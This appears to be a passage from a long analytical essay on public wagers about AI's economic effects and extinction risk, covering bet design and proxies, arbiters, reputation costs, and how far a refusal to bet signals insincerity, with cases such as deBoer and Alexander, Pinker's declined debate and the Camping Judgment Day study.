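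The condition about job categories is the worst drafted. The Bureau of Labor Statistics sorts jobs into 23 major groups and more than 800 detailed occupations, and deBoer didn't say which he meant. If each category had a 0.1% chance of losing half its jobs in three years, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would do so is about 2% for 23 groups and 55% for 800 occupations. One trader suggested that interpreters and translators were already very vulnerable. Kling, an economist, thought deBoer had been rash to include the condition, and *zeshen's Shortform* sides with deBoer on everything except this condition.

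Most of the other limits drew the opposite complaint. Readers told deBoer that he had no chance of losing on a figure as high as 18% unemployment. He replied in a comment on Kling's post that AI was supposedly about to put huge numbers of people out of work, and that unemployment had reached 15% five years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI. He found it very hard to choose limits that some other catastrophe wouldn't break. With a limit of 10%, he could lose because of a bad recession, but with a limit of 18%, he might still win even if AI put 20 million Americans out of work.

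Alexander answered that his median date for AGI was in the early 2030s and that effects this large might take a few more years. According to *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* (2026), he offered to make the same bet for 2036. In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), deBoer saw this as another motte and bailey, a retreat from an extravagant claim to a safer one. But he attributed the extravagant claim in that interview, that half of all jobs would disappear within a couple of years, to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Alexander had no duty to bet on someone else's forecast.

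His counter-offer needed work too, because deBoer's limits were too tight for a ten-year bet. DeBoer would lose if productivity grew by an unremarkable 2% a year, which would make it 22% higher by 2036, or if shares rose by 13% a year. The two men would have had to rewrite most of the bet, and they had not agreed on terms when deBoer gave the interview on 18 February.

It would have made sense for Kling to bet on deBoer even though he disagreed with him. Setting aside his worry about the job categories, Kling gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning, but he also thinks that many or all of the limits will be broken within six or eight years. Anyone who judged his view of AI by his side of the bet would have mistaken him for a sceptic.

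### From a forecast of AGI to a bet on jobs

Readers of Alexander's *My AI Opinions* tried something similar in June. Alexander defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034. One reader reasoned that employment in those jobs should be collapsing by the end of 2027, and challenged him to a bet in which he would win $3,000 if it was and lose $1,000 if it wasn't.

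Those odds match Alexander's 25%, but his forecast was for a different event. On Astral Codex Ten, he also estimated the *diffusion gap*, the time between AI that *could* do 90% of these jobs and AI that *does* half of them. He gave a 25% chance that it would be under three years and a 50% chance that it would be under ten. Another reader multiplied the two 25% figures and got about 6% for AI doing half of all knowledge work by 2030. This is a rough minimum, since it leaves out cases such as AGI in 2028 followed by very fast adoption. But a collapse by the end of 2027 must be less likely than that, and even at 6% Alexander would have expected to lose $750 on the bet.

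The readers considered several other versions. One suggested betting on a 5% fall in knowledge-work employment by the end of 2027. This assumed that a 50% fall would be spread evenly over ten years, but companies might adopt AI in bursts. Another offered to bet $10 against $10,000 that graduate unemployment, then about 3%, would rise above 20%. But the rate would stay low if graduates who lost office jobs to AI found other kinds of work.

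Employment might also hold up for a better reason. If AI did 90% of the work and total output grew tenfold, the remaining 10% could keep as many people busy as before. One person in the discussion noted that AI was already writing most code, while the market for programmers had barely changed. On the other hand, employment could collapse in an ordinary recession. One reader suggested looking for unemployment and productivity rising together, which is a better sign that AI is replacing workers than either alone.

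Alexander's forecast is about what AI can do, so a faithful bet would have to test that. The two sides could choose 50 knowledge-work jobs at random, give an AI a month of real work from each, and ask employers to grade the results without knowing who produced them. Alexander would win if the AI did well enough in 45 of the jobs. This would be a good test, but it would cost far more than the $4,000 at stake.

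### Common failures and what it costs to fix them

Most of these problems are of five kinds:

| Failure | Example | Possible remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proxy is too weak | Five public prompts stand in for mastery of composition | A larger, secret test | Someone has to write it and keep it secret |
| Something else triggers the proxy | A recession breaks one of deBoer's limits | Several measures, or a rule that AI must be the cause | More terms to negotiate, or a judgement about causes |
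| Someone exploits the wording | An opponent claims victory because one tiny occupation shrank | Precise definitions and a minimum size | Long contracts that still have gaps |
| The judge is not neutral | Caplan rules on his own bet | A named arbiter | The arbiter needs time, and may disappear |
| Events overtake the question | Image models refuse to draw humans | Rules for changing or cancelling the bet | The bet may lapse just when it matters |

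A bet on a weak proxy can be settled while the underlying disagreement remains. In 2022 the researchers Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, responded to a claim that AI had a more than 30% chance of becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years. They thought this was greatly overstated and offered a bet, which two people accepted. Both researchers had conceded by December 2023, before even three years had passed. They had been wrong about the pace of AI, but it was still unclear whether AI would be dangerous.

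Bets on unemployment are especially likely to be settled by something other than AI. In *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$*, Grilo wagers that US unemployment in 2027 will be below 8%. Manheim said he took the other side partly because he expected powerful AI soon, and partly because he was pessimistic about US economic policy and thought a recession increasingly likely. If he wins, the result alone won't show which of his reasons was right.

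Using several measures helps if the rule for combining them is sensible. Suppose three measures each have an 80% chance of responding to a real AI upheaval and a 10% chance of a false alarm, all independently. If any one of them is enough, the bet will catch 99% of real upheavals but have a 27% chance of a false alarm. Requiring two changes these figures to 90% and about 3%, which is much better. Remmelt and Marcus (a first name, not Gary Marcus) use a two-out-of-three rule for this reason in their bet on an AI crash. DeBoer chose the any-one rule with 17 measures. Even if each had only a 2% chance, independent of the others, of failing for reasons unrelated to AI, he would have a 29% chance of losing for such reasons.

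Their thresholds could have become outdated, however, because a fixed sum soon becomes too low in a fast-growing industry. They count Nvidia's data-centre revenue as having crashed only if it falls below $8.5 billion in a quarter. A company whose revenue had grown to ten times its threshold could lose 85% of its sales without meeting the condition. Defining a crash as a percentage fall from the peak would have avoided this.

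A bet can also require that AI cause the outcome. When Christiano proposed to Yudkowsky a bet on rapid growth, he wanted it to count only if both of them felt that the growth came from automation and not, say, from recovery after a pandemic. This condition keeps the bet close to the real disagreement, but it lets the loser dispute the cause. Moll and MacAskill instead chose a mechanical rule for recessions, at the risk of excluding some real AI growth.

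Naming an arbiter is easy at the start, when nobody knows who will benefit. Moll and MacAskill's terms call for a neutral arbiter but leave the choice until later, so the two sides might have to agree on one in the middle of a dispute. Caplan named three substitutes, starting with Tabarrok, to declare a winner if he or Karnofsky dies or becomes incapacitated, but in that case nobody pays. The no-payment rule is sensible for ordinary deaths over 20 years, but it also means Karnofsky can't collect if AI kills either of them.

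Clauses that cancel a bet also change its odds. Suppose a pessimist gives world output a 20% chance of halving, and thinks half of that risk comes from an AI-assisted war. The sceptic, who worries about losing because of an unrelated conflict, asks to cancel the bet if there is any major war. If the pessimist expects no other wars, they now have a 10% chance of winning and a 10% chance of cancellation, so their chance of winning if the bet stands is 0.1 / 0.9, or 11%. They should now ask for at least 8 to 1, compared with 4 to 1 before.

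### When "badly worded" is a fair objection

Nearly every bet has some flaw in its wording, so pointing one out proves little about the objector's motives. A better test is whether they offer an improvement. Moll wanted to exclude rebounds from a recession, and MacAskill wanted to count only humans. Each clause protected the person who proposed it but also dealt with a real defect, and two days after Moll's first proposal they had a bet worth $300,000.

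Alexander's reply to deBoer passes this test because he named a date at which he would bet and gave a reason for it, though the reply would have been stronger if it had also proposed new limits. DeBoer could have made a counteroffer too, such as five years if he thought ten was too long. Marcus also passes, although the bet he suggested was less precise than the one he criticised. Someone who rejects one wording after another and never says what they would accept is probably avoiding the bet.

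A person who declines a bet does not always have to propose a better question. If both sides expect the same near future, no wording will make them disagree about it, and drafting a good bet can take hours that neither side wants to spend. But neither of these is an objection to the wording, so a person who declines for either reason should say so instead of criticizing the wording.

A bet on extinction can be worded clearly. Caplan and Yudkowsky needed only a date and a test of whether any biological humans were still on the Earth's surface. A pessimist can have excellent reasons to refuse that bet, but unclear wording is not one of them. A permanent loss of human control is much harder to define. People might go on working and voting while AI systems made every important decision, and no statistical agency would announce the change. A pessimist can therefore fairly refuse a bet that uses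 GDP or unemployment as a proxy. But someone who publicly gives loss of control a 20% chance should be able to describe one situation that would count and a similar one that would not. Otherwise, neither they nor anyone else knows what the 20% refers to.

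## Time costs and unequal effects on reputation

Even a bet with clear terms and a reliable opponent may not be worth making. Both sides have to negotiate it, follow the evidence and settle up years later, and other people may draw the wrong conclusion from the result.

### The hours behind a small bet

A reader asked Remmelt and Marcus why they had staked $5,000 against $25,000 on an AI crash instead of $50 against $250. If Remmelt gives a crash a 25% chance, his expected gain is $25 at the small stakes and $2,500 at the large ones. Both bets need the same definitions, the same checks on three companies' revenue and the same conversation at the end. If this work takes him ten hours, he can expect to earn $2.50 an hour from the small bet and $250 an hour from the large one. Many people would decline the small bet at that rate even if they were sure of their forecast.

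Even a small bet can take a long time to settle. Moll and MacAskill agreed on a $300,000 bet within two days, while Alexander's $100 bet about five pictures caused three years of argument. A reader of deBoer's offer to Alexander suggested that the betting norm comes from traders, who bet all day and look suspicious if they suddenly stop. A trader can make one more bet with almost no extra effort, but most other people have to set everything up first.

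Inviting bets can produce more offers than anyone has time to negotiate. The AI Futures Project asked sceptics to challenge the forecasts in *AI 2027*, its detailed scenario of how AI might develop. Many did, and when the team described the response, it had confirmed only two bets and was still working through the rest. In one of them, Diego Basch will win $100 if AI has not reached the team's "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028, and will otherwise pay $100. Even this bet needs a third person, Guillermo Rauch, to judge it.

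Famous people receive many challenges without inviting them. Dourado wrote that strangers frequently bombarded him with belligerent or offbeat challenges to his claims. He imagined that Cowen, who had more than 20 times as many Twitter followers, must find such challenges exhausting. Someone who gets ten proposals a week and spends half an hour on each would spend 260 hours a year, or six and a half working weeks, just considering them. A public figure therefore has to ignore most challengers, so a challenger learns very little from getting no answer.

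A public figure can handle the demand in less time by publishing one set of terms with a minimum stake and accepting the first few people who meet them. Prediction markets take even less effort. A Manifold user opened a market on deBoer's offer without Alexander or deBoer having to negotiate anything, and traders could take a side in a minute or two. The price isn't evidence about either man, though, unless he trades in the market himself.

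Lack of time is a good reason to ignore a stranger's $100 bet, but a poor reason to refuse a bet whose terms someone else has already written, especially for a person who has spent months arguing about the same question.

### Ten losses in a row

Reputation is usually a bigger concern than time. One of Caplan's readers argued that people who bet publicly almost never stake enough money for it to matter more to them than prestige. If so, the break-even rule leaves out most of what they stand to gain or lose.

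Suppose a pessimist gives catastrophe a 20% chance over the next ten years and thinks the risk is the same every year. The yearly chance is then

1 − 0.8^(1/10) = 2.2%.

Each January for ten years, the pessimist makes a one-year prepaid bet and receives $100. Ignoring interest, they break even on average by promising to repay $102.26 in December. Even if the pessimist is exactly right about the risk, they have an 80% chance of losing all ten bets.

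The table compares pessimists and moderates who make ten such bets at their own break-even terms and lose every one. The last column shows how strongly the losses favour a sceptic who gave catastrophe a 1% chance over the decade.

| Chance of catastrophe in ten years | Yearly chance | Chance of losing all ten bets, if the estimate is right | Total cost of ten losses | Evidence in the sceptic's favour |
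|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 95% | $5 | 1.04 to 1 |
| 20% | 2.2% | 80% | $23 | 1.24 to 1 |
| 50% | 6.7% | 50% | $72 | 2 to 1 |
| 90% | 20.6% | 10% | $259 | 9.9 to 1 |

All four people have lost all ten of their bets. An observer who treats each bet as a coin toss would put the chance of such a record at 1 in 1,024 and conclude that all four are hopeless forecasters. That is unfair to the person at 20%, whose ten losses are no more informative than one lost ten-year bet would have been. It is much less unfair to the person at 90%, whose estimate has done badly. The amounts lost reflect this difference quite well, because the person at 90% has lost more than ten times as much as the person at 20%.

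The misunderstanding gets worse when many people bet. If the chance of catastrophe over the decade were 20% and 50 pessimists each made these ten bets, there would be an 80% chance that they would lose all of them. Critics could then point to 500 failed bets, although all 500 depended on whether a catastrophe happened in the same ten years.

A pessimist who loses a bet gives opponents something to quote against everyone who worries about AI. If the bet is on extinction, nobody would be left to credit the pessimist for winning or criticise the sceptic for losing. A sceptic who accepts such a bet therefore risks money but almost no reputation, and can win in public every year.

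Even slight damage to reputation can rule out the yearly bet. The sceptic at 1% would want at least $100.10 back each December, and the pessimist at 20% would pay at most $102.26, which leaves only about $2 a year to divide between them. They should not bet if the pessimist would pay more than that to avoid one embarrassing headline, or if either of them values the time spent sending the money at more than that.

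Dourado adds that people who bet on their beliefs increase a risk they already carry, because their careers also depend on being right. A researcher known for warnings about AI would lose both reputation and money if the catastrophe didn't happen. The usual financial advice would be to hedge by betting the other way, but Dourado thinks it is psychologically hard to bet on your own failure without making it more likely. A pessimist who bet against catastrophe would also look like a fraud, even if the bet was sensible insurance.

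Critics can make a forecast look bad even without a bet. In his November letter to Alexander, Pinker noted that *AI 2027*, which Alexander co-wrote, had called 2027 the most likely year, and that 2027 was about six weeks away. He added that the median dates were somewhat later. But readers could easily think that Alexander expected extinction in 2027, although the scenario Pinker had just quoted has AI killing nearly everyone in mid-2030. The most likely year can also be quite unlikely. Someone who gives 2027 a 15% chance and every other year less still expects 2027 to pass without the event.

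### Scoring the record, and shaming people who refuse

Defenders of betting can answer much of this. A pessimist can publish the odds and the probability of losing with each bet, and ask people to judge the whole record by money or bits rather than by the number of wins. The record should also include bets that a pessimist can win before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky's forecast about the mathematics olympiad, for instance, earned him some credit for his views on AI progress.

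Caplan's oath includes a promise never to shame a loser. If everyone kept it, most of the reputational argument for refusing to bet would disappear. But a pessimist has to worry about everyone who hears about the bet, and most of them haven't made that promise. Publishing the odds also helps only with readers who look at them.

The promise doesn't protect people who refuse, either. In July 2015 Caplan challenged the commentator John Podhoretz to a bet about a nuclear Iran, and Caplan (2015) published highlights of their exchange on Twitter. Podhoretz said he would bet but asked why Caplan wanted such long odds. Caplan answered that Podhoretz, unlike him, had claimed to be very confident. Podhoretz accused him of hedging and made chicken noises. After another round, Podhoretz said he was too bored to go on. Caplan replied "come take my money!" and left the offer open.

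Caplan was right to ask for odds, because he could have been much less confident in the prediction than Podhoretz was and still have expected to lose an even-money bet. But Podhoretz treated the request as cowardice, and a pessimist who asks for long odds on doom can expect some of the audience to react the same way.

The exchange also shows that refusing a bet can hurt a person's reputation. A pessimist challenged to bet may have to choose between being mocked now for refusing and probably being mocked later for accepting. Some will accept to avoid looking afraid, so accepting becomes weaker evidence of what a person believes as the betting norm makes refusing more shameful.

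### Betting to be noticed

Publicity can also be a benefit, and some people bet mainly to get it. Colbourn said in the comments on Grilo's post that his major motivation was signalling. He wanted to show how serious he was, and to get people who were sure that AI posed no near-term danger to put up money too. If interest in the bet led even one more person to take the danger as seriously as he did, he would count it as a win.

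His choices fit that explanation. He thought a smaller bet would have had less impact, since Caplan and Yudkowsky had already made one. He would have preferred five years but accepted less than four so that the first bet of this kind and size would go ahead. He thought a bet against an enthusiast for fast AI development would have sent a stronger signal than one against someone who already took the risk seriously. Another commenter pointed out that a bank loan would have done much less for the cause.

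To see how much this matters, let *v* be the value of the publicity to the pessimist, as a fraction of the money they receive at the start. For the prepaid bet described earlier, the break-even probability falls to

1 − (1 + *v*)(1 + *r*)^*T* / *k*.

Ignoring publicity, Colbourn's bet with Grilo breaks even at a 44% credence in catastrophe, assuming 3% interest. If he valued the publicity at €3,000, the break-even credence would fall to 28%. At about €7,900, the bet would be worth taking even for someone who gave catastrophe no chance, because €10,000 now plus the publicity would be worth as much as the repayment. An observer can't work out his credence from the bet without knowing how much he valued the publicity.

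Several commenters disliked the practice for this reason. One thought it slightly bad for people to present public bets as judgements about the facts when they expect to lose money and hope to make up the loss in publicity. As a more extreme example, this commenter cited the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who bet in 2023 that bitcoin would reach $1 million within 90 days and conceded before the time was up. Another said that betting for attention makes all bets less useful as evidence of what people believe.

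Colbourn denied that he expected to lose money, given his forecast of doom and his hopes for his investments. That may be true, but it is his own account of his beliefs, and the bet was supposed to check such accounts.

The bet is still some evidence that Colbourn is worried. A person who thought AI was harmless would have no obvious reason to buy publicity for a campaign to pause it, unless they earned money or admiration from the campaign. The publicity mainly makes it hard to tell how worried he is. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 25% and someone who put it at 60% could both have good reason to take the same bet, if the first cared more about publicity.

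### Alexander challenges Pinker

In autumn 2026 Alexander, a pessimist, challenged Pinker, a sceptic, to a public debate, and Pinker declined. Alexander wrote on X on 20 September that Pinker had done "enough calling us paranoid and preposterous" and should defend his position against someone who would push back. He offered to debate him "anywhere, anytime", with an audience vote and money at stake. The size of the stake is unclear, as Pinker's description says only that there was "money on the line" and gives no figure.

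Pinker (2026) declined the challenge six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, comparing it to a duel in which he would fire his pistol into the ground. He argued that formal debates reduce a complex issue to two sides, reward clever put-downs and depend on who is in the audience. Alexander had called him a veteran of dozens of debates, but Pinker said he had done only one of this type, with Matt Ridley against Malcolm Gladwell and Alain de Botton. Gladwell opened that debate by calling Pinker's hair effeminate. Pinker's side won, but he didn't think anyone had learned much. He said he shared Alexander's appreciation of bets but thought they should be about "verifiable predictions, not audience persuasion".

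He was right about the vote. At an earlier public debate on AI, described in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, 67% of the audience initially agreed that AI was an existential threat, and 92% said they might change their minds. If the side that gains votes wins, the side that starts at 67% can gain at most 33 percentage points, while its opponents can gain 67. The starting split therefore affects who is likely to win, as do the speakers' skill and the choice of audience. A sceptic who is certain that AI will not kill us could still expect to lose the vote, while one with secret doubts might expect to win it easily. Taking an even-money bet on the result would show that Pinker thought he had at least a 50% chance of persuading the room, which has little to do with how likely he thinks catastrophe is.

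In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) conceded on 6 October that live debates are bad for finding the truth, but said he had proposed one because he considered Pinker's public writing on AI dishonourable. He wanted to read Pinker's words back to him on a stage, asking "Really?" after each sentence. He joked that he chose a debate because California law forbids duels. He also apologised for the podcasters and debating societies that had pursued Pinker with offers to host the event.

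On that account, the money was part of a dare. It made refusing harder and would have penalized whoever lost the vote, but it did not test a belief about AI. Alexander said he had never debated in public, and he thought he was challenging an experienced debater, so he may have been willing to take a bet he expected to lose. Colbourn similarly accepted poor terms to get attention.

Pinker's answer only partly passes the test of offering an improvement, because he named a better kind of bet but no particular prediction. Alexander could have taken up the suggestion, and his letter contains plenty of material for such a bet. He accuses Pinker of having doubted since 2019 that AI would get much smarter, and quotes him as saying in 2023, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". But neither man seems to have later offered the other a bet on a prediction. Pinker's November reply returned to the argument,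 and Robbins, whose satire awards each man points for his arguments, mentions no bet either.

Pinker wrote that Alexander put the chance of extinction at between one in five and one in three, making it more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination, and he linked to the nomination odds on Polymarket, a prediction market. Traders can put a useful price on the nomination because they will know the result within two years and the winners will be able to spend the money.

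The two men could have bet on a question about intelligence. Pinker argues that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can keep rising, and that any system is good at some problems and bad at others. Alexander expects each generation of AI to improve at nearly everything. They could pick 20 unrelated tasks that today's best models usually fail, and bet on how many the next generation will usually pass. Alexander should expect improvement on most of them, and Pinker on only some. The result would be some evidence about their theories of intelligence, but not much about whether AI will want to harm anyone. Drafting the terms might take a few days, which is not much for two people who have already written such long letters (Pinker's second reply alone is a 52-minute read).

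## How much a refusal says about sincerity

Pinker turned down Alexander's wager, but that is a poor reason to think he doubts his own view of AI. A refusal should count less against someone if sincere people would often refuse the same offer.

Suppose an observer is 80% confident that a speaker believes the probability of catastrophe they state, and that 70% of sincere people and 95% of insincere people would refuse a particular bet. Out of 100 such speakers, 56 of the 80 sincere ones and 19 of the 20 insincere ones would refuse. Since 56 of the 75 refusals come from sincere people, an observer who sees a refusal should be about 75% confident that the speaker is sincere. If the challenger improved the offer until only 20% of sincere people would refuse it, while insincere people still refused at the same rate, there would be 16 sincere refusals and 19 insincere ones, and the observer's confidence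 after a refusal would fall to about 46%.

These inputs are illustrative, since nobody knows how often sincere pessimists refuse bets. The table adds two more invented cases and shows what the observer should think if the bet is accepted.

| Offer | Sincere people who refuse | Insincere people who refuse | Confidence after a refusal | Confidence after an acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary challenge | 70% | 95% | 75% | 96% |
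| Carefully designed bet | 20% | 95% | 46% | 98% |
| $100 bet with a well-known writer | 70% | 75% | 79% | 83% |
| $10,000 bet | 90% | 99.5% | 78% | 99% |

A well-known writer can easily afford to lose $100 and may gain readers by accepting the bet, so an insincere one has little reason to refuse. An observer therefore learns almost nothing from either answer. Accepting a large bet is much stronger evidence of sincerity, unless the bettor is also buying publicity, but so many sincere people would refuse one that a refusal is still weak evidence of insincerity.

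Most real offers are closer to the ordinary challenge than to the carefully designed bet. A sincere person may decline because money would be worthless after a catastrophe, the other side might not pay, both sides expect the same near future, the bet is badly worded, or it would take too much time or do too much harm to their reputation. A better offer would pay the pessimist first, let them secure the repayment without locking up money they want to spend, and break even at a probability well below the one they have stated for the same deadline. Even then, one refusal would leave the observer close to 50% confident that the person is sincere.

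Cowen, on Marginal Revolution, infers what worriers believe deep down from the fact that few or none of them buy the puts he suggests. But hardly anyone buys far out-of-the-money puts. If 97% of sincere worriers and 99% of insincere ones would never buy them, an observer who is 80% confident that a worrier is sincere should lower that to 79.7% on learning that the worrier hasn't bought any.

Repeated refusals add less evidence of insincerity than they seem to. An observer who treated five refusals of the ordinary challenge as independent would go from 80% confidence that the person is sincere to about 46%. But if the person gave the same good reason each time, the last four refusals add almost no evidence.

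### Five dollars before Judgment Day

Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012), in *The Economics of Faith*, tested the sincerity of followers of Harold Camping, a Christian broadcaster who had announced that Judgment Day would fall on 21 May 2011. Earlier that month, the researchers offered each volunteer a choice between $5 at once and larger sums, up to $500, four weeks later. Of the 23 followers in the final sample, 22 preferred $5 now to $500 after the date. The researchers offered the same choice to members of a Seventh-day Adventist church, who also expect a Judgment Day but set no date for it, and the median member was willing to wait for $7.

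This test avoids most of the problems with bets on doom. The followers received money before the date and owed nothing afterwards. They chose in private, so they could not have been trying to impress each other. The Adventists were similar people who did not expect the world to end that month, and their answers made it unlikely that the followers just distrusted the researchers' promise to pay. Augenblick and colleagues calculate that a typical follower must have been at least 98.6% sure of the prophecy.

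The same test would be much less useful for AI. A person who sees a 30% chance of catastrophe before the payment date should ask for 43% more than they otherwise would, but the median Adventist wanted 40% more just for waiting four weeks. The researchers could detect near-certainty about a close date, but they would struggle to tell a 30% credence from ordinary impatience.

Some people declined to take part because the study seemed too much like gambling, or like work on the Sabbath. The researchers thought these were probably the stricter Christians. If so, the people who refused were more devout than those who accepted, and it would have been a mistake to read their refusal as a sign of weak faith.

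### Signs of a principled refusal

An observer can learn more from how someone refuses. In a 2026 exchange on the EA Forum, a sceptic offered bets of up to $10,000 against short AI timelines. One person asked how the bet would work and said some forms made no sense at any odds. But this person was open to taking $1,000 now and repaying $2,000 plus interest in 2035, and admitted that the sceptic would have to trust them. Those terms break even at a 50% chance that the debt never falls due. The refusal looks principled because the person named a defect in the offer and proposed terms the sceptic could have accepted.

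A refusal is also stronger evidence about sincerity if the person has stated a probability and a deadline, because otherwise nobody can tell which bets they should accept. Yglesias complains that AI optimists call everyone with safety concerns a "doomer" and then wonder why these people don't act as if the world were doomed. Someone who gives catastrophe a 5% chance has no reason to act that way.

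A principled person also applies the same rule to bets that would favour them. A pessimist who puts the chance of catastrophe at 30%, but refuses to bet on it because a dollar would be worth only a tenth as much afterwards, should be unusually willing to bet *against* it. If they would win $10 should nothing happen and lose $100 otherwise, the expected benefit is 0.7 × $10, or $7, and the expected cost is 0.3 × $100 × 0.1, or $3. A pessimist who refuses this bet too must have a reason other than the one they gave, though it could be a good one, such as not wanting to look like a fraud. Similarly, someone who calls GDP too crude to bet on shouldn't claim to have been right when GDP jumps.

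An insincere person could imitate most of this. A specific counteroffer is the hardest part to fake, because the challenger might say yes.

### Jobs, equity and pensions

People also reveal what they believe through much larger decisions than these bets. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that Jacob Coxon gave up his equity in Anthropic to leave. Kanchwala (2026) adds in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that his stock options would have vested two months later. His giving up a share of the profits makes it hard to believe that his warnings were a form of advertising, which is what critics often say of warnings from AI companies. He did gain an audience, with more than 100 million views within days, but he could have had both the audience and the equity by waiting two months.

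Although a resignation is therefore good evidence of sincerity, staying is poor evidence of insincerity. Hubinger has stayed at Anthropic despite his warning, perhaps because he thinks he can reduce the danger more from inside. Even Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author and the president of MIRI, advised Coxon to consider organising his coworkers instead of quitting, though he was later glad that Coxon ignored the advice.

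*Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino 2026) summarises the podcast on which Soares gave this account. He also said that he does not save for retirement and that humanity more likely than not has less than a decade left. This is a much clearer answer than Bloom got from the professor at the festival. But Soares stopped contributing about ten years ago, so his current forecast can't have been the original reason. His move from Google to MIRI in 2014 is better evidence of his sincerity. It probably cost him far more than any of the bets between pessimists and sceptics, and he made it when AI risk attracted much less attention.

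Not saving is generally a weak signal of what someone believes about AI catastrophe. *You can't really bet on doom* points out that some people care little about the distant future or are bad at saving anyway. Others may be copying their colleagues. In *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, a writer on the EA Forum describes a workplace where a new employee could easily stop saving without sharing the forecast behind the habit.

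Saving for retirement is an equally weak sign of insincerity in someone who gives catastrophe only a modest probability. A 10% risk, the figure considered in The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), lowers a pension's expected value by only about a tenth, and an employer's contribution could easily outweigh that loss.

Donations can be far larger than bets. An AI safety researcher who goes by Henry gives a third of his income to AI safety charities, according to a report by the journalist Rob Price, reproduced in Chinese in *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光* (不懂经, 2026). On a salary of $150,000, that would be $50,000 a year, 200 times what Caplan staked against Colbourn. Henry has also given up dating to concentrate on the work, and is building a shelter against engineered diseases, with three years of food, for under $10,000. He asked Price for a pseudonym, so he can't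 expect much public credit. We still have only his word for it, whereas Augenblick and colleagues controlled the payments in their experiment.

These sacrifices are much better evidence that someone takes the danger seriously than that they believe a particular probability. Henry puts the chance that AI will threaten everyone's survival within a few years at about 50%. A moderate who puts it at 2% could reasonably make the same donations, because even a 2% chance of everyone dying is terrible.

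### Scoring forecasts without money

A dated forecast can test a particular number without anyone having to bet. A *proper scoring rule* is a way of marking forecasts that gives people their best expected score when they report what they believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. If someone announces a probability *f*, the penalty is

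(*f* − *o*)²,

where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better.

Suppose a pessimist privately thinks there is a 20% chance of a $100 billion AI-assisted cyberattack before 2030. The table shows what they should expect from three possible announcements.

| Announced probability | Penalty if it happens | Penalty if it does not | Expected penalty at a credence of 20% |
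|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.1825 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Someone who has a credence of *p* and announces a probability of *f* should expect a penalty of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)². Only the second term depends on *f*, and it is zero when *f* equals *p*. The forecaster doesn't need an opponent, and the value of money after the event doesn't matter.

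The rule only weakly discourages small exaggerations. A writer who believes 20% but announces 30% adds only 0.01 to their expected penalty, and might accept that for a better headline. The rule also fails for extinction. If everyone dies, nobody will work out the scores, so only the penalties for a world that survives can affect a forecaster's reputation. A pessimist who cared only about reputation should announce 0%, whatever they believed. Public scoring therefore works for cyberattacks and mathematics competitions, but a pessimist could be honest about those and still exaggerate the chance of extinction.

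### People who feared nuclear war

In 2026 someone on X responded to the demand for bets by asking whether people who worried about nuclear war were hypocrites if they did not make extreme financial decisions.

Many people who saw nuclear war as a real possibility went on with ordinary life. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies of what people thought and did. Respondents in Pittsburgh put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average, and those in Chicago at one in two. About 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving one as poor. Yet most people did not write to politicians, sign petitions or give money to campaigns. Fiske compares them to a friend with cancer who had a one-in-three chance of dying and carried on much as before.

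Antinuclear activists held only somewhat stronger opinions than other people. The main difference was that activists often thought about nuclear war and believed that citizens could help prevent it. Someone who feels powerless may do nothing about a danger they sincerely fear.

But fear of war does seem to have affected people's finances. Russett and Slemrod (1992), in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, analysed telephone surveys from 1990 and found that people who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be savers, even after controlling for many economic and psychological differences. *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* compares 20 rich countries in the early 1980s. A 10 percent increase in the share of people who thought a world war likely was associated with a private saving rate 4.1 percentage points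 lower. That seems too large to be the effect of fear alone, and neither study can rule out other differences between people or countries as the cause.

The comparison with people who feared nuclear war is a good reply to anyone who expects sincere AI pessimists to empty their bank accounts. If the two groups are alike, though, AI pessimists should still save somewhat less on average than similar people who aren't worried. A researcher could look for that difference in a large survey, but nobody could reliably detect it from one person's pension.

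In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, the blogger thezvi argues that a small but real risk of nuclear war shouldn't radically change what people do unless their actions affect the risk. He thinks a normal life is worth living even for someone who expects AI catastrophe fairly soon. Many prominent pessimists think they can affect the risk from AI, so their work is better evidence of what they believe than their savings are. *You can't really bet on doom* finds that many of them devote a lot of time and money to the cause, but concedes that those who do are also the ones we are most likely to notice.

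### Sincere and wrong

Camping's followers passed a stricter test of sincerity than any AI pessimist has faced, but their prediction was wrong. When 21 May arrived and nothing happened, some looked for mistakes in the timing. Two hours after the predicted start, the moderator of their online forum posted an essay suggesting that the Rapture would come at midnight in Jerusalem instead.

A reader of Lermen's proposal about policy bets doubted that challengers would change their minds about AI even if pessimists put large sums into a perfect financial instrument. The challengers would be partly right to keep their views. They would learn that the pessimists were sincere, which is a reason to hear them out, but they would not learn whether AI systems will develop dangerous goals or whether anyone could stop those systems.

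Widespread repetition doesn't make a warning more credible either. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, discusses Coxon's post in terms of an *availability cascade*, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. This can happen whether the claim is true or false.

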